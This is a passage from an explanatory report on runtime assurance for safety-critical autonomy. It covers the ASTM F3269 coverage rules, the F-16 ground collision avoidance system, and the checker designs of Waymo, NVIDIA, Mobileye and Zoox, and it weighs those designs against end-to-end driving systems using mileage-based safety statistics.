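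The designer must also work out where the protection exists at all. For each recovery function, let D_RF be the set of operating conditions in which engineers can assure that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor, let D_M be the set in which they can assure that it detects misbehaviour. The coverage of the whole system is then

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

At every point in this set, at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work. Suppose engineers have assured a car's fallback controller up to 30 metres per second on dry roads and 20 on wet ones, and its monitor at any speed by day but only up to 15 at night. The system then covers daytime driving up to 30 metres per second on dry roads and 20 on wet ones, and night driving up to 15 on both.

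ASTM does not permit designers to use the system in conditions that its monitors and recovery functions do not cover. Nagarajan and colleagues describe designers starting with everything the complex function is meant to do, then either developing more monitors and recovery functions to fill the gaps or giving up the uncovered conditions. In the example, a network that drove very well at night would still be limited to 15 metres per second.

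ASTM also recommends, but does not require, that designers specify an acceptable rate of false alarms, prevent frequent switching between functions, and avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

### What changed in 2021

ASTM published the first edition in 2017 as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. In 2021 ASTM widened the scope, noting that the practice may also suit some aspects of crewed aircraft and ground systems, and allowed a human to act as either the complex function or a recovery function. It also added the coverage calculation and allowed a monitor to examine the complex function's output directly, whereas the 2017 monitor checked the aircraft's state. Designers can combine several monitors, as long as an arbitrator turns their recommendations into a single choice.

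The 2017 edition of F3269 advised manufacturers to keep the recovery function's commands as simple as practicable. The best practices in the 2021 edition omit that advice, and the edition focuses on whether enough evidence supports a component. A large, complicated checker could therefore qualify if its developers could assure it. F3269 is a precedent for using a verified checker, but the 2021 edition does not require that checker to be small.

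The 2021 version is the latest edition. ASTM lists it as active and includes it in its 2026 book of standards.

### The regulators' position

Following an ASTM standard doesn't guarantee approval, because the aviation authority has to accept the standard as a way of showing compliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can do this by public notice, as when *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) accepted F3264-24, ASTM's specification for certifying normal-category aeroplanes. FAA staff helped to revise F3269, but that doesn't mean the FAA has accepted it. In 2020 Cofer described the goal as a standard good enough for the FAA to let manufacturers keep developing a complex function without recertifying the aircraft.

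The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more explicit about the role of runtime monitoring. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, while EASA treats it as a remedy for uncertainty left by the design-time evidence. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA expects applicants to provide evidence about how they trained the network and how far people can understand its outputs. Where that evidence is incomplete, they can add "safety risk mitigation", such as monitoring the network's output and switching to a traditional backup system. EASA considers this more likely to be necessary for critical functions and for systems with more authority, and it may require the backup to be independent of the network. But a monitor can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security.

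European rules are still in development. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA planned to follow its first proposal with a second in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing design-time guidelines for machine learning, which were scheduled for publication in June 2026 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). This work suggests that regulators and industry do not expect runtime checkers to make design-time evidence unnecessary.

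EASA does accept the checker's logic almost completely for AI-based tools that approved organisations use in their work. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation directors, suggests that such a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. The suggestion does not cover a network that controls an aircraft.

### A network that guides a taxiing aircraft

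Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, applied runtime assurance to a neural network that helps an aircraft steer on the ground. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. The system has to keep the aircraft on the paved surface without stopping unnecessarily on the runway.

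Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional methods:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's movements from the GPS velocity signal. This is the preferred estimate.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor works from measured acceleration, starting from the best estimate that the other two have provided. It is the last resort, for when neither of them is available.

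A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. The contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt, depending partly on how far from the centreline it predicts the aircraft will be. The slow setting reduces unnecessary stops because the aircraft needs less distance to stop at low speed, which leaves time for the network to correct its estimate and for the monitors' confidence to rise. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the aircraft should resume after slowing or stopping.

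The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct. They then tested the system with two networks they had deliberately trained badly. One learned only from morning images and was tested at 4 p.m., and the other learned only from afternoon images and was tested at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the design can cope with a badly trained network, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

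In 2022 researchers from NASA and Boeing tried a similar design in a flight simulator. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, examines where to set the limit on the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The researchers started runs from many positions and headings. Almost every run broke a 30-foot limit, about half stayed within a 40-foot limit, and all stayed within a 50-foot limit. A tight limit would cause constant interventions, while a loose one might let the aircraft leave the runway. With the 40-foot limit, runs that began left of the centreline did much better than those that began right of it. The researchers suggest following this up by examining the training data, the camera position and the controller.

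The aircraft monitor can also ignore brief errors. One of its rules raises an alarm only if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for about 10 seconds. At 10 knots, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves about 9 metres sideways in that time and may still be on a wide runway. At 20 metres per second, a car with the same heading error would move 3.5 metres sideways, about the width of a lane, in one second.

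### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Unlike the taxiing systems, which were research projects, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is in regular service. It takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example in F3269, with the pilot as the unassured function. A licence is some evidence of a pilot's competence, but a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

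According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system gets the aircraft's position from GPS and the shape of the ground from a digital terrain database. While the pilot flies, software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began, and compares it with the terrain nearby and ahead. When waiting any longer would leave too little room to recover, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is no longer heading for the ground.

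The calculation resembles the one for the braking car. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second, at 30 degrees below the horizontal, so it loses 100 metres of height per second. Rolling upright and beginning to pull up takes 1.5 seconds, during which it loses 150 metres. It then curves upwards with a constant acceleration of 40 metres per second squared at right angles to its path, which gives a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 metres. It loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 metres before it is level. The recovery therefore has to start at least 284 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the measured position.

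The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. Avoiding collisions comes last because taking control must not create a new danger or interrupt a pilot who is deliberately flying low. This is why the recovery starts at the last moment. If the system in the example acted five seconds earlier, it would take over at about 780 metres and interfere with many safe dives. Pilots can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

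In one rescue described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system detected the coming crash and rolled the aircraft upright. The most recent official count, in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, before the system was introduced, the US Air Force estimated that flying into terrain caused 75% of F-16 deaths and 26% of aircraft losses.

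Each of these rescues is strong evidence, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would almost certainly have died. The count does not include unnecessary activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it doesn't give a success rate. AFRL's 98% figure is an estimate of how many such accidents the system could prevent. The record took a long time to build. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research, with flight tests on the chosen F-16 beginning in 2009. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and the Air Force was still upgrading the F-16 version in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

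### How well the comparison fits a car

Auto GCAS supports the central claim for a small checker. Nobody can verify a pilot's reasoning or a neural network's, but Auto GCAS works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or mistaken.

However, the aircraft system has a much easier perception problem than a car's checker. Surveyors can map terrain in advance, and the terrain does not move, so the system needs only the aircraft's position and never has to recognise anything. Most of what a car might hit is not on any map. Under ASTM's rules, a car's checker could use a pedestrian's position only if the input manager had turned the sensor data into assured data. Range checks can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, and comparing sensors may reveal that one of them has failed, but neither check can detect a pedestrian that all of the sensor software has missed.

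Recovery is also simpler for an aircraft than for a car. Rolling upright and pulling up is the right response to almost any imminent crash into the ground, and the sky above is usually empty. A car that brakes hard may have another vehicle close behind, and unnecessary braking can cause harm.

Taxiing is closer to driving than flying is, because the aircraft is on the ground among other vehicles. But in the Boeing taxiing example in EASA's 2024 guidance, air traffic controllers know the position and intentions of every aircraft at the airport and keep them apart. Drivers on a public road have no such controller. The example also limits the aircraft to 30 knots, or 10 in turns, and pilots watch the system throughout and can override it.

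Collins Aerospace's taxiing project aimed to keep the aircraft on the pavement. Its next project was collision avoidance in flight, where the goal was to keep a required distance from other aircraft, "given assumptions about traffic behavior".

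## The case for a checker as capable as the driving function

A stopping-distance formula works well for a car behind a stationary lorry, but city traffic is harder to judge. Suppose a car enters a bend at 15 metres per second while another, 60 metres away, approaches at the same speed. For a moment the two point straight at each other, and a checker that extended both paths in straight lines would predict a head-on collision in two seconds. A checker with a map of the lanes would expect both cars to follow the curve. Similarly, the car should stop behind a van waiting at a red light, but if the van is parked, crossing the centre line may be the only way past.

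Some hazards don't block the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, gives the example of a vehicle on fire where the lanes are still clear enough to drive through. A checker that only measured distances would approve the path. According to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026), Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July 2026 because one had entered the site of a fire in Las Vegas when its software missed the thick smoke.

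Some engineers conclude that a checker for city driving must understand the scene about as well as the driving function does. Such a checker is either partly learned or a complete second driving system, which makes it harder to verify. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor can't be verifiable, avoid needless interventions and protect widely all at once. They point out that automatic emergency braking may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances, can protect widely without needless interventions, but only by using the car's full perception, which is too complex to verify. Waymo, NVIDIA, Mobileye and Zoox have all accepted learned components in or around the checker, and so have given up a complete proof.

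### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's driving software derives from a model too large to run in a car, so engineers train a smaller one with the same structure to reproduce its behaviour. A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model, which can relate images to general knowledge, interprets unusual scenes such as the burning vehicle. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. Waymo says a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" then verifies these trajectories.

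The model makes this easier by producing more than a trajectory. Its components pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning no engineer has assigned. Embeddings carry a lot of information, but ordinary code cannot test a trajectory against them. The model therefore also produces structured outputs:

- objects, such as other vehicles;
- semantic attributes, which describe what something is or what state it is in;
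- roadgraph elements, which describe the layout of the road.

With outputs like these, software can move the car along the trajectory in small steps and check whether its outline ever overlaps an object's predicted position, and whether the car would leave the road or enter a junction against a red light. Training still adjusts the whole model together, so Waymo keeps a main advantage of an end-to-end policy.

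*SafetyNet* (2021), an earlier design, pairs a learned planner with a fallback layer whose checks correct mistakes in planning but not in perception. In simulations, the layer rejected trajectories mainly because they left the drivable surface, touched the predicted path of another road user, left an infeasible gap, changed the steering too sharply or hit a static obstacle. It reduced simulated collisions by 95%, but passive driving rose by 29.5%.

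Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the validation layer as "a separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every proposed trajectory against traffic laws and hard physical constraints. The checks use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo considers this design essential for driverless operation at scale and contrasts it with pure end-to-end systems.

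"Hard" describes how the layer responds to a violation it has found, not how reliably it finds violations. A stopping distance can be calculated from physics, but a learned estimate of whether a cyclist is about to turn can be wrong. Waymo offers no proof that the layer will catch every dangerous trajectory.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. In the December account, the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them, so at least some of the layer's information seems to come from the model it checks. If the shared encoder missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian would be missing from the object list too. The layer could still catch the mistake if it processed sensor data itself, but Waymo does not say whether it does. The layer's independence can't be inferred from the fleet's good crash record, which reflects the whole system.

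Waymo also has an AI "Critic", which is separate from the validation layer. It searches road logs and simulations for poor driving so that engineers can improve the software, but it cannot stop a trajectory during a drive.

### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

The Mercedes-Benz CLA has two driving stacks, each containing all the software from perception to control. NVIDIA supplies both as part of its DRIVE AV software. An end-to-end stack, which runs a model from the Alpamayo family, handles the core driving. A classical safety stack runs in parallel and is built on Halos, NVIDIA's full range of safety hardware, software and development tools.

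Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, explained how the car chooses between them in a January 2026 speech, which appears in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*:

1. Both stacks run at the same time.
2. A "policy and safety evaluator" judges whether Alpamayo can handle the situation confidently and safely.
3. If it can, Alpamayo drives.
4. If not, control goes to the classical stack, which Huang described as simpler and safer.

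Huang says NVIDIA has two stacks because nobody could know the end-to-end one was perfectly safe without driving it forever. The classical stack is "fully traceable", meaning engineers can follow how it reached a decision. It took six or seven years to build.

A diagram in NVIDIA's Halos product brief (2025) shows a slightly different process, in which the end-to-end model and the modular stack both feed a set of safety guardrails. The guardrails also receive information about anomalies and uncertainty, then send either a "validated E2E plan" or a "fallback plan" to the controls.

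Huang says the choice depends on confidence in the situation, while the diagram shows the guardrails validating a particular plan. The difference matters because a network that has failed to detect a stopped lorry may still have high confidence that the road is empty. Comparing its plan with the obstacles detected by the classical stack could reveal the mistake. NVIDIA may well do both, but these documents don't explain how the evaluator calculates confidence, how much confidence it requires or whether the evaluator is learned.

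A "classical" driving stack can still use neural networks. NVIDIA's safety report describes modular driving software that runs more than 20 of them, alongside conventional vision algorithms, to build a model of the surroundings. A planner then scores a set of possible trajectories. The report covers NVIDIA's modular software in general, not the CLA in particular, but the car's safety stack probably also needs neural networks to interpret camera images.

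In a text reposted by Self Driving Cars 360, NVIDIA describes the Halos guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions. A deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong. NVIDIA also calls the second stack "safety-certified". Certification is evidence of a rigorous development process, but it does not prove that the stack will detect every pedestrian.

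One clear advantage of a complete second stack over a simple fallback controller is that it can keep driving. *The Safety Shell* (2023) used simulation to compare a design that chooses among several driving channels against a system that only enforced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The simpler system could not keep the car moving in any test where an object remained in front of it, and its interventions required braking at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. With three channels, the Safety Shell needed such hard braking in only one of the tests, and then only at speeds above 10 metres per second.

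The CLA's system is Level 2 driver assistance, so a human has to supervise it throughout. Its safety record will therefore be weak evidence of how well the evaluator would work alone. The evaluator's ability to work alone will matter more in the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes plans to use the same two parallel stacks at Level 4, where the car drives itself without supervision under specified conditions.

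### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback

The driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye began with majority voting. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the company's approach, distinguishes between a "miss", when the perception system fails to detect a danger, and a "ghost", when it detects one that isn't there. Showing by road testing alone that misses are rare enough would take more than a billion hours, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars.

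The paper's solution is to have separate teams of engineers build three subsystems on different technologies, and to brake only if at least two detect a danger. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, the vote misses it with probability at most 3cp², where c allows for some dependence between the failures. The same bound holds for ghosts. Letting any one subsystem trigger the brakes would make misses even rarer but produce about three times as many ghosts as a single subsystem.

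Voting works for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to brake. It does not work when three systems each draw the car's lane, because the three curves will all differ slightly and none will have a majority. For such cases Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, propose the Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme:

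- The primary predicts where the lane is.
- The guardian checks whether that prediction is valid.
- The fallback makes its own prediction of where the lane is.

If the guardian accepts the primary's prediction, the car uses it. Otherwise the car uses the fallback's.

The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. When the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, the car uses the wrong lane. When the guardian rejects the primary, rightly or wrongly, the car still has the correct lane unless the fallback is wrong too. If the three fail independently with probabilities p, g and f, the probability that the whole scheme fails is

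pg + pf + gf − 2pgf

If all three probabilities equal ε, this becomes 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give the error as order ε². If each component has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the scheme's chance of failing in that hour is about one in 333,000.

The formula also supports using a capable checker. Suppose the primary and the fallback still fail with probability 0.001, but a crude guardian misjudges the prediction with probability 0.1. The scheme then fails with probability 0.0002, which is only five times better than using the primary alone. If the guardian is as reliable as the other two components, the scheme is more than 300 times better than the primary alone. These figures assume independent failures, and anything that makes two components fail together would raise the scheme's failure probability.

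Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use a small mathematical example to prove that training one large network on all sensors together can waste a sensor. The correct answer is +1 or −1, and radar and lidar each report it directly, with error rate ε. The camera's information is equally accurate, but a network has to multiply three inputs together to recover it. If engineers train a separate network for each sensor and take a majority vote, they can easily reach an error of order ε². A network trained on all the sensors at once stays at an error of ε for a time T/ε, where T is the time a network needs to learn from the camera alone. For ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 times T. The joint network quickly learns to rely on radar and lidar, and after that it makes too few mistakes to learn much from the camera. The example does not show that this happens in real cars.

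Mobileye has applied the principle by building one development vehicle that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone. In a production car, according to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the camera system is the backbone and the radar-lidar system makes serious failures rarer. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider Mobileye's end-to-end network acceptable as a less reliable, redundant component. They don't specify which sensors supply the primary, the guardian and the fallback.

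### Zoox's collision avoidance system

Zoox makes the clearest claim that its checker has separate perception. Its safety case, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), describes a main system that perceives the surroundings, predicts what others will do and plans a trajectory. An extra layer then uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the trajectory is safe or whether to intervene.

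A Zoox job notice, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, describes the Collision Avoidance System as running in parallel with the main AI on limited computing power. The system processes raw sensor data with a mixture of deep learning and "geometric, interpretable algorithms", and looks for near-collisions along the car's intended path. It is therefore partly learned, but its job is narrower than the main AI's because it only has to assess that path.

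A Zoox patent from July 2024, listed by Justia, describes one way to do this. The software receives a trajectory and draws a contour around an object in the sensor data. It moves the simulated car and the contour forward in time and measures the distance between them. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a cyclist 25 metres ahead is riding in the same direction at 4 metres per second, then after four seconds the car has covered 40 metres and the cyclist 16, which leaves a gap of 1 metre. A checker could reject the trajectory well before that point. Zoox's cars may not work this way, since companies often patent methods they don't use.

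Giving the checker such a narrow job also has drawbacks. A system that looks for near-collisions probably wouldn't stop for smoke unless something solid was in the way. Perception errors can also make a system predict a collision that isn't going to happen. According to a recall file published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a Zoox test vehicle braked too hard in April 2024 because its software wrongly expected a collision, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. The file attributes the error to the driving software as a whole, so the collision checker may not have been responsible.

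Zoox combines the risks from its software, vehicles and operations into a single estimate, which must meet the company's target before any safety-relevant change. But according to The Next Web, Zoox doesn't publish the estimate or how much safer than a human driver it requires its cars to be. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) says the framework is the company's own method, not an independent certification. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the collision checker contributes.

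### How the four designs compare

The companies' descriptions leave important gaps, especially about how often the checkers intervene.

| Design | What the checker sees | What it may do | Is it learned? | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: validation layer | Every proposed trajectory, and apparently some outputs of the driving model | Act as a backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision | At least partly | Whether it has its own perception; what replaces a rejected trajectory; how often it intervenes |
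| NVIDIA: evaluator and classical stack | Outputs of both stacks, with signs of anomalies and uncertainty | Pass on the end-to-end plan or switch to the classical stack | The classical stack probably is, in part; the evaluator may be | How it measures confidence; when it switches; how often it does so |
| Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz: Primary-Guardian-Fallback | The primary's prediction, and whatever evidence the guardian uses to judge it | Accept that prediction or choose the fallback's | Not stated for the guardian | Which sensors serve each role; measured failure rates; how independent the failures are |
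| CleanTechnica: Zoox's collision avoidance system | Sensor data through its own perception, and the planned trajectory | Intervene against the trajectory | Partly | Which manoeuvres it can command; which parts are learned; how often it intervenes |

### Is a learned checker any easier to trust?

One objection is that a learned checker is as hard to verify as the network it checks. Its perception lacks a specification for the same reason the driving function's does. An unverified checker still adds a second implementation, but Jackson and colleagues think this gives less confidence than people often assume. A third learned system added to check the second would be just as hard to verify.

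The component that chooses between two systems also becomes critical. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires this component to meet ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level. It must also complete the switch before the original failure becomes dangerous. Engineers can verify code that only passes on one plan or the other, but if the choice depends on a learned estimate of confidence, that estimate is just as critical and much harder to verify. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the logic for switching between redundant systems has its own failure modes, which research on driving algorithms tends to neglect.

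Defenders of learned checkers reply that it is easier to check a proposal than to generate one. A planner that can choose from five steering angles and five accelerations in each of the next six seconds has 25⁶, or about 244 million, possible trajectories, but the checker has to examine only the one it proposes. If that trajectory has 64 waypoints and there are 50 objects nearby, the checker needs 3,200 distance calculations to determine whether the car comes too close to any of them. Ordinary code can do this in a tiny fraction of a second, and engineers can verify that code.

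This argument works well for planning but less well for perception. The 3,200 calculations are useful only if the list of 50 objects is complete. Having a proposed trajectory doesn't make that list easier for the checker to produce, except that it can save some work by looking only along the proposed path, as Zoox's system does. Certified control is meant to save more by requiring the driving function to supply evidence that the path is clear, but none of the four companies describes using it.

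A better reply is that a checker may be easier to test, even if nobody can verify it. Topan, Anand and colleagues compare two tests in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. Engineers can measure how often emergency braking reacts to objects that aren't there by replaying recorded sensor data and counting the false alarms, since each one is a failure whatever would have happened next. Testing whether a car avoids collisions when it turns across traffic requires a simulation in which other vehicles respond to the car, which costs orders of magnitude more. Mobileye likewise tests its perception on recordings from billions of miles of driving by customers. Missed dangers are harder to test for than false alarms, because the recordings have to contain enough real dangers.

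Combining several systems could also reduce the testing needed. If failures occur at random, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in N hours takes about 3N failure-free hours, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Topan and colleagues put the goal for fatal failures at one in 10 million to 100 million hours, so a single system would need at least 30 million hours of driving without a fatal failure. With Mobileye's scheme, three independent components could reach one failure in 10 million hours if each failed once in about 5,500 hours. Each component would need about 16,000 failure-free hours of testing.

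That is a huge saving, but it depends on the failures being independent, and testing each component alone can't show that they are. Engineers would have to test the components together, on the same roads and in the same weather, and look for times when two fail at once. At the failure rates in this example, two independent components would fail in the same hour only about once in 30 million hours, so ruling out a somewhat higher rate would again take tens of millions of hours of testing.

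## The case for a single learned system without an independent checker

Adding a checker reduces testing only if the checker fails independently of the driving function, and showing that independence could take about as much driving as testing one system alone. The alternative is to make a single end-to-end policy good enough to drive without an independent checker, and to demonstrate this with road data. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi make most of the arguments for this approach, although not all three use it in their own vehicles.

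### What the three companies say they have

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, told a conference in 2025 that the company used to build separate modules because they were easier to debug. Tesla has scrapped that code in favour of an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Separate code might still limit or override the driving that this architecture generates.

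Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, trains one large model to turn sensor data into driving decisions. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, the engineering consultant Dickmann (2025) describes riding in a Wayve test car that handled narrow German streets well under a human driver's supervision. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the design must also be "functionally safe", because developers can't just add data and hope that hallucinations go away. Wayve and the chipmaker Qualcomm offer a package that combines Wayve's driving software with active safety systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles*.

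Waabi, which develops driverless lorries, advertises "a single, verifiable end-to-end AI model". However, Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) says that the company checks in several steps that commands are reasonable and within approved limits before they reach the steering and brakes. This is a form of runtime checking, though a much simpler one than judging whether the road ahead is clear.

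Calling a system "end-to-end" doesn't rule out an independent checker either. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded and list safety filters among the structures that such systems may contain. The view that an end-to-end policy needs no independent checker therefore goes further than these companies' descriptions of their own products.

### What a checker might get wrong

Elluswamy, whose reasons for end-to-end learning qwagrox reprints in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, claims that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined. End-to-end training adjusts every parameter in the network, including those that process the camera images, according to how a small change in that parameter would affect the final driving error. The network can therefore learn to keep a useful detail, such as which way a pedestrian is looking, even if no engineer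 has specified it.

A checker that reads a list of objects can use only the information in that list. If one person at the kerb is waiting for a bus and another is about to cross, a list of positions and speeds doesn't show that difference, so the checker must either accept a path past both people or reject a path past both. A network that uses the whole image might be able to tell them apart. Engineers can add more fields to the list, but only for differences they have anticipated.

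Elluswamy also argues that human values are easier to learn from data than to write as code. In one of his examples, from Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, a car has to decide how to deal with a puddle. Going round it may mean briefly using the oncoming lane, which is sensible if the lane is empty. A checker that forbade crossing the centre line would reject this manoeuvre, while one that allowed it would have to check how far ahead the lane was clear. Every such exception adds code that somebody has to verify.

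As the network improves, a fixed checker makes more wrong interventions for each right one. Suppose 10 in a million proposals are dangerous, and the checker catches 90% of dangerous proposals but also rejects 0.1% of safe ones. It stops 9 dangerous proposals and about 1,000 safe ones. If engineers improve the network until only one proposal in a million is dangerous, the checker still rejects about 1,000 safe ones but stops an average of only 0.9 dangerous ones.

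Even so, the checker may be worth having, because unnecessary braking usually does much less harm than a collision. If every dangerous proposal would have caused a crash, the checker in this example prevents more crashes than it causes as long as fewer than 9 in 1,000 wrong interventions lead to one. With the better network, the limit falls to 0.9 in 1,000. Whether to keep the checker therefore depends on how often unnecessary braking causes crashes, and automatic emergency braking provides some evidence on this.

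Kendall also objects to hybrids on practical grounds. He says that combining a rule-based stack with a learned one can often produce a system with the weaknesses of both, or just add cost and complexity, though some people in the industry still want end-to-end AI "with hard constraints". He gives no measurements to support this objection.

### Training the network to be safe

If the checker's rules are crude, developers can try to teach the network safe behaviour directly. Copying human drivers is not enough because, as Guan and colleagues explain, a network trained this way may drift slightly from human behaviour into situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes larger errors. One remedy, used in ChauffeurNet, is to add artificial disturbances to the recorded driving so that the network also learns to recover. Developers can also use reinforcement learning in simulation,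 where the network learns from the consequences of its own mistakes.

Wayve trains generative world models, which simulate how a scene will develop. Kendall says this training has produced cautious behaviour, such as slowing down in fog or, at a junction where the view is blocked, creeping forward until the car can see. Waabi searches its simulator for difficult cases using adversarial optimisation, in which software adjusts a scenario to make the driving function fail.

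These methods can make dangerous behaviour much rarer, but they don't rule it out. Suppose training assigns a penalty of 1,000 for a collision and 1 for slowing down unnecessarily. If slowing at a certain kind of junction would prevent a collision once in 10,000 visits, it avoids an average penalty of 0.1 per visit but adds one of almost 1, so training will favour driving through without slowing. Raising the collision penalty to 100,000 reverses that choice, but may also make the car slow down too often elsewhere. Changing the penalty also doesn't help with hazards that never appear in the recordings or the simulator.

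A verified checker enforces its limit whenever its assumptions hold, even in rare cases. Anyone who omits the checker needs other evidence that the remaining failures are rare enough.

### How many miles would prove it?

The obvious evidence is a long record of safe driving. The calculation for failure-free hours, which statisticians call the rule of three, also works for miles. Human drivers in the United States have roughly 1 fatality per 100 million miles. A fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

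In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock popularised the argument that test driving alone is not a practical way to prove that autonomous cars are safe. They calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

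The 300 million miles in the rule-of-three example are enough only if no fatalities occur. A single fatality raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 fatalities and, in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 8.8 billion miles.

Tesla's unsupervised record is growing quickly but is far short of this. In July 2026 the company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one notable incident per 127,000 miles, and the result depends on what counts as notable. The total had reached 1 million miles by September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In December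 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but these may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Even if all 10 million were unsupervised and nobody had died, the fatality rate could still be as high as 30 per 100 million miles.

Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news item, says that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 4.99 million km by 18 October without injuring anyone. Human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over that distance. If the comparison is fair, a fleet no safer than those drivers would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having no injury crashes.

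This would be good evidence about ordinary injury crashes. To apply it to deaths, we would have to assume that the software's fatal crashes have fallen in the same proportion as its injury crashes. A network might almost never hit the car in front at a junction but still fail to recognise an overturned lorry on a motorway at night.

A system can also have a clean injury record despite a number of minor crashes. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, had been in eight crashes within about two months of starting service. That count is weak evidence of how safe the car is without the mileage and the severity of the crashes.

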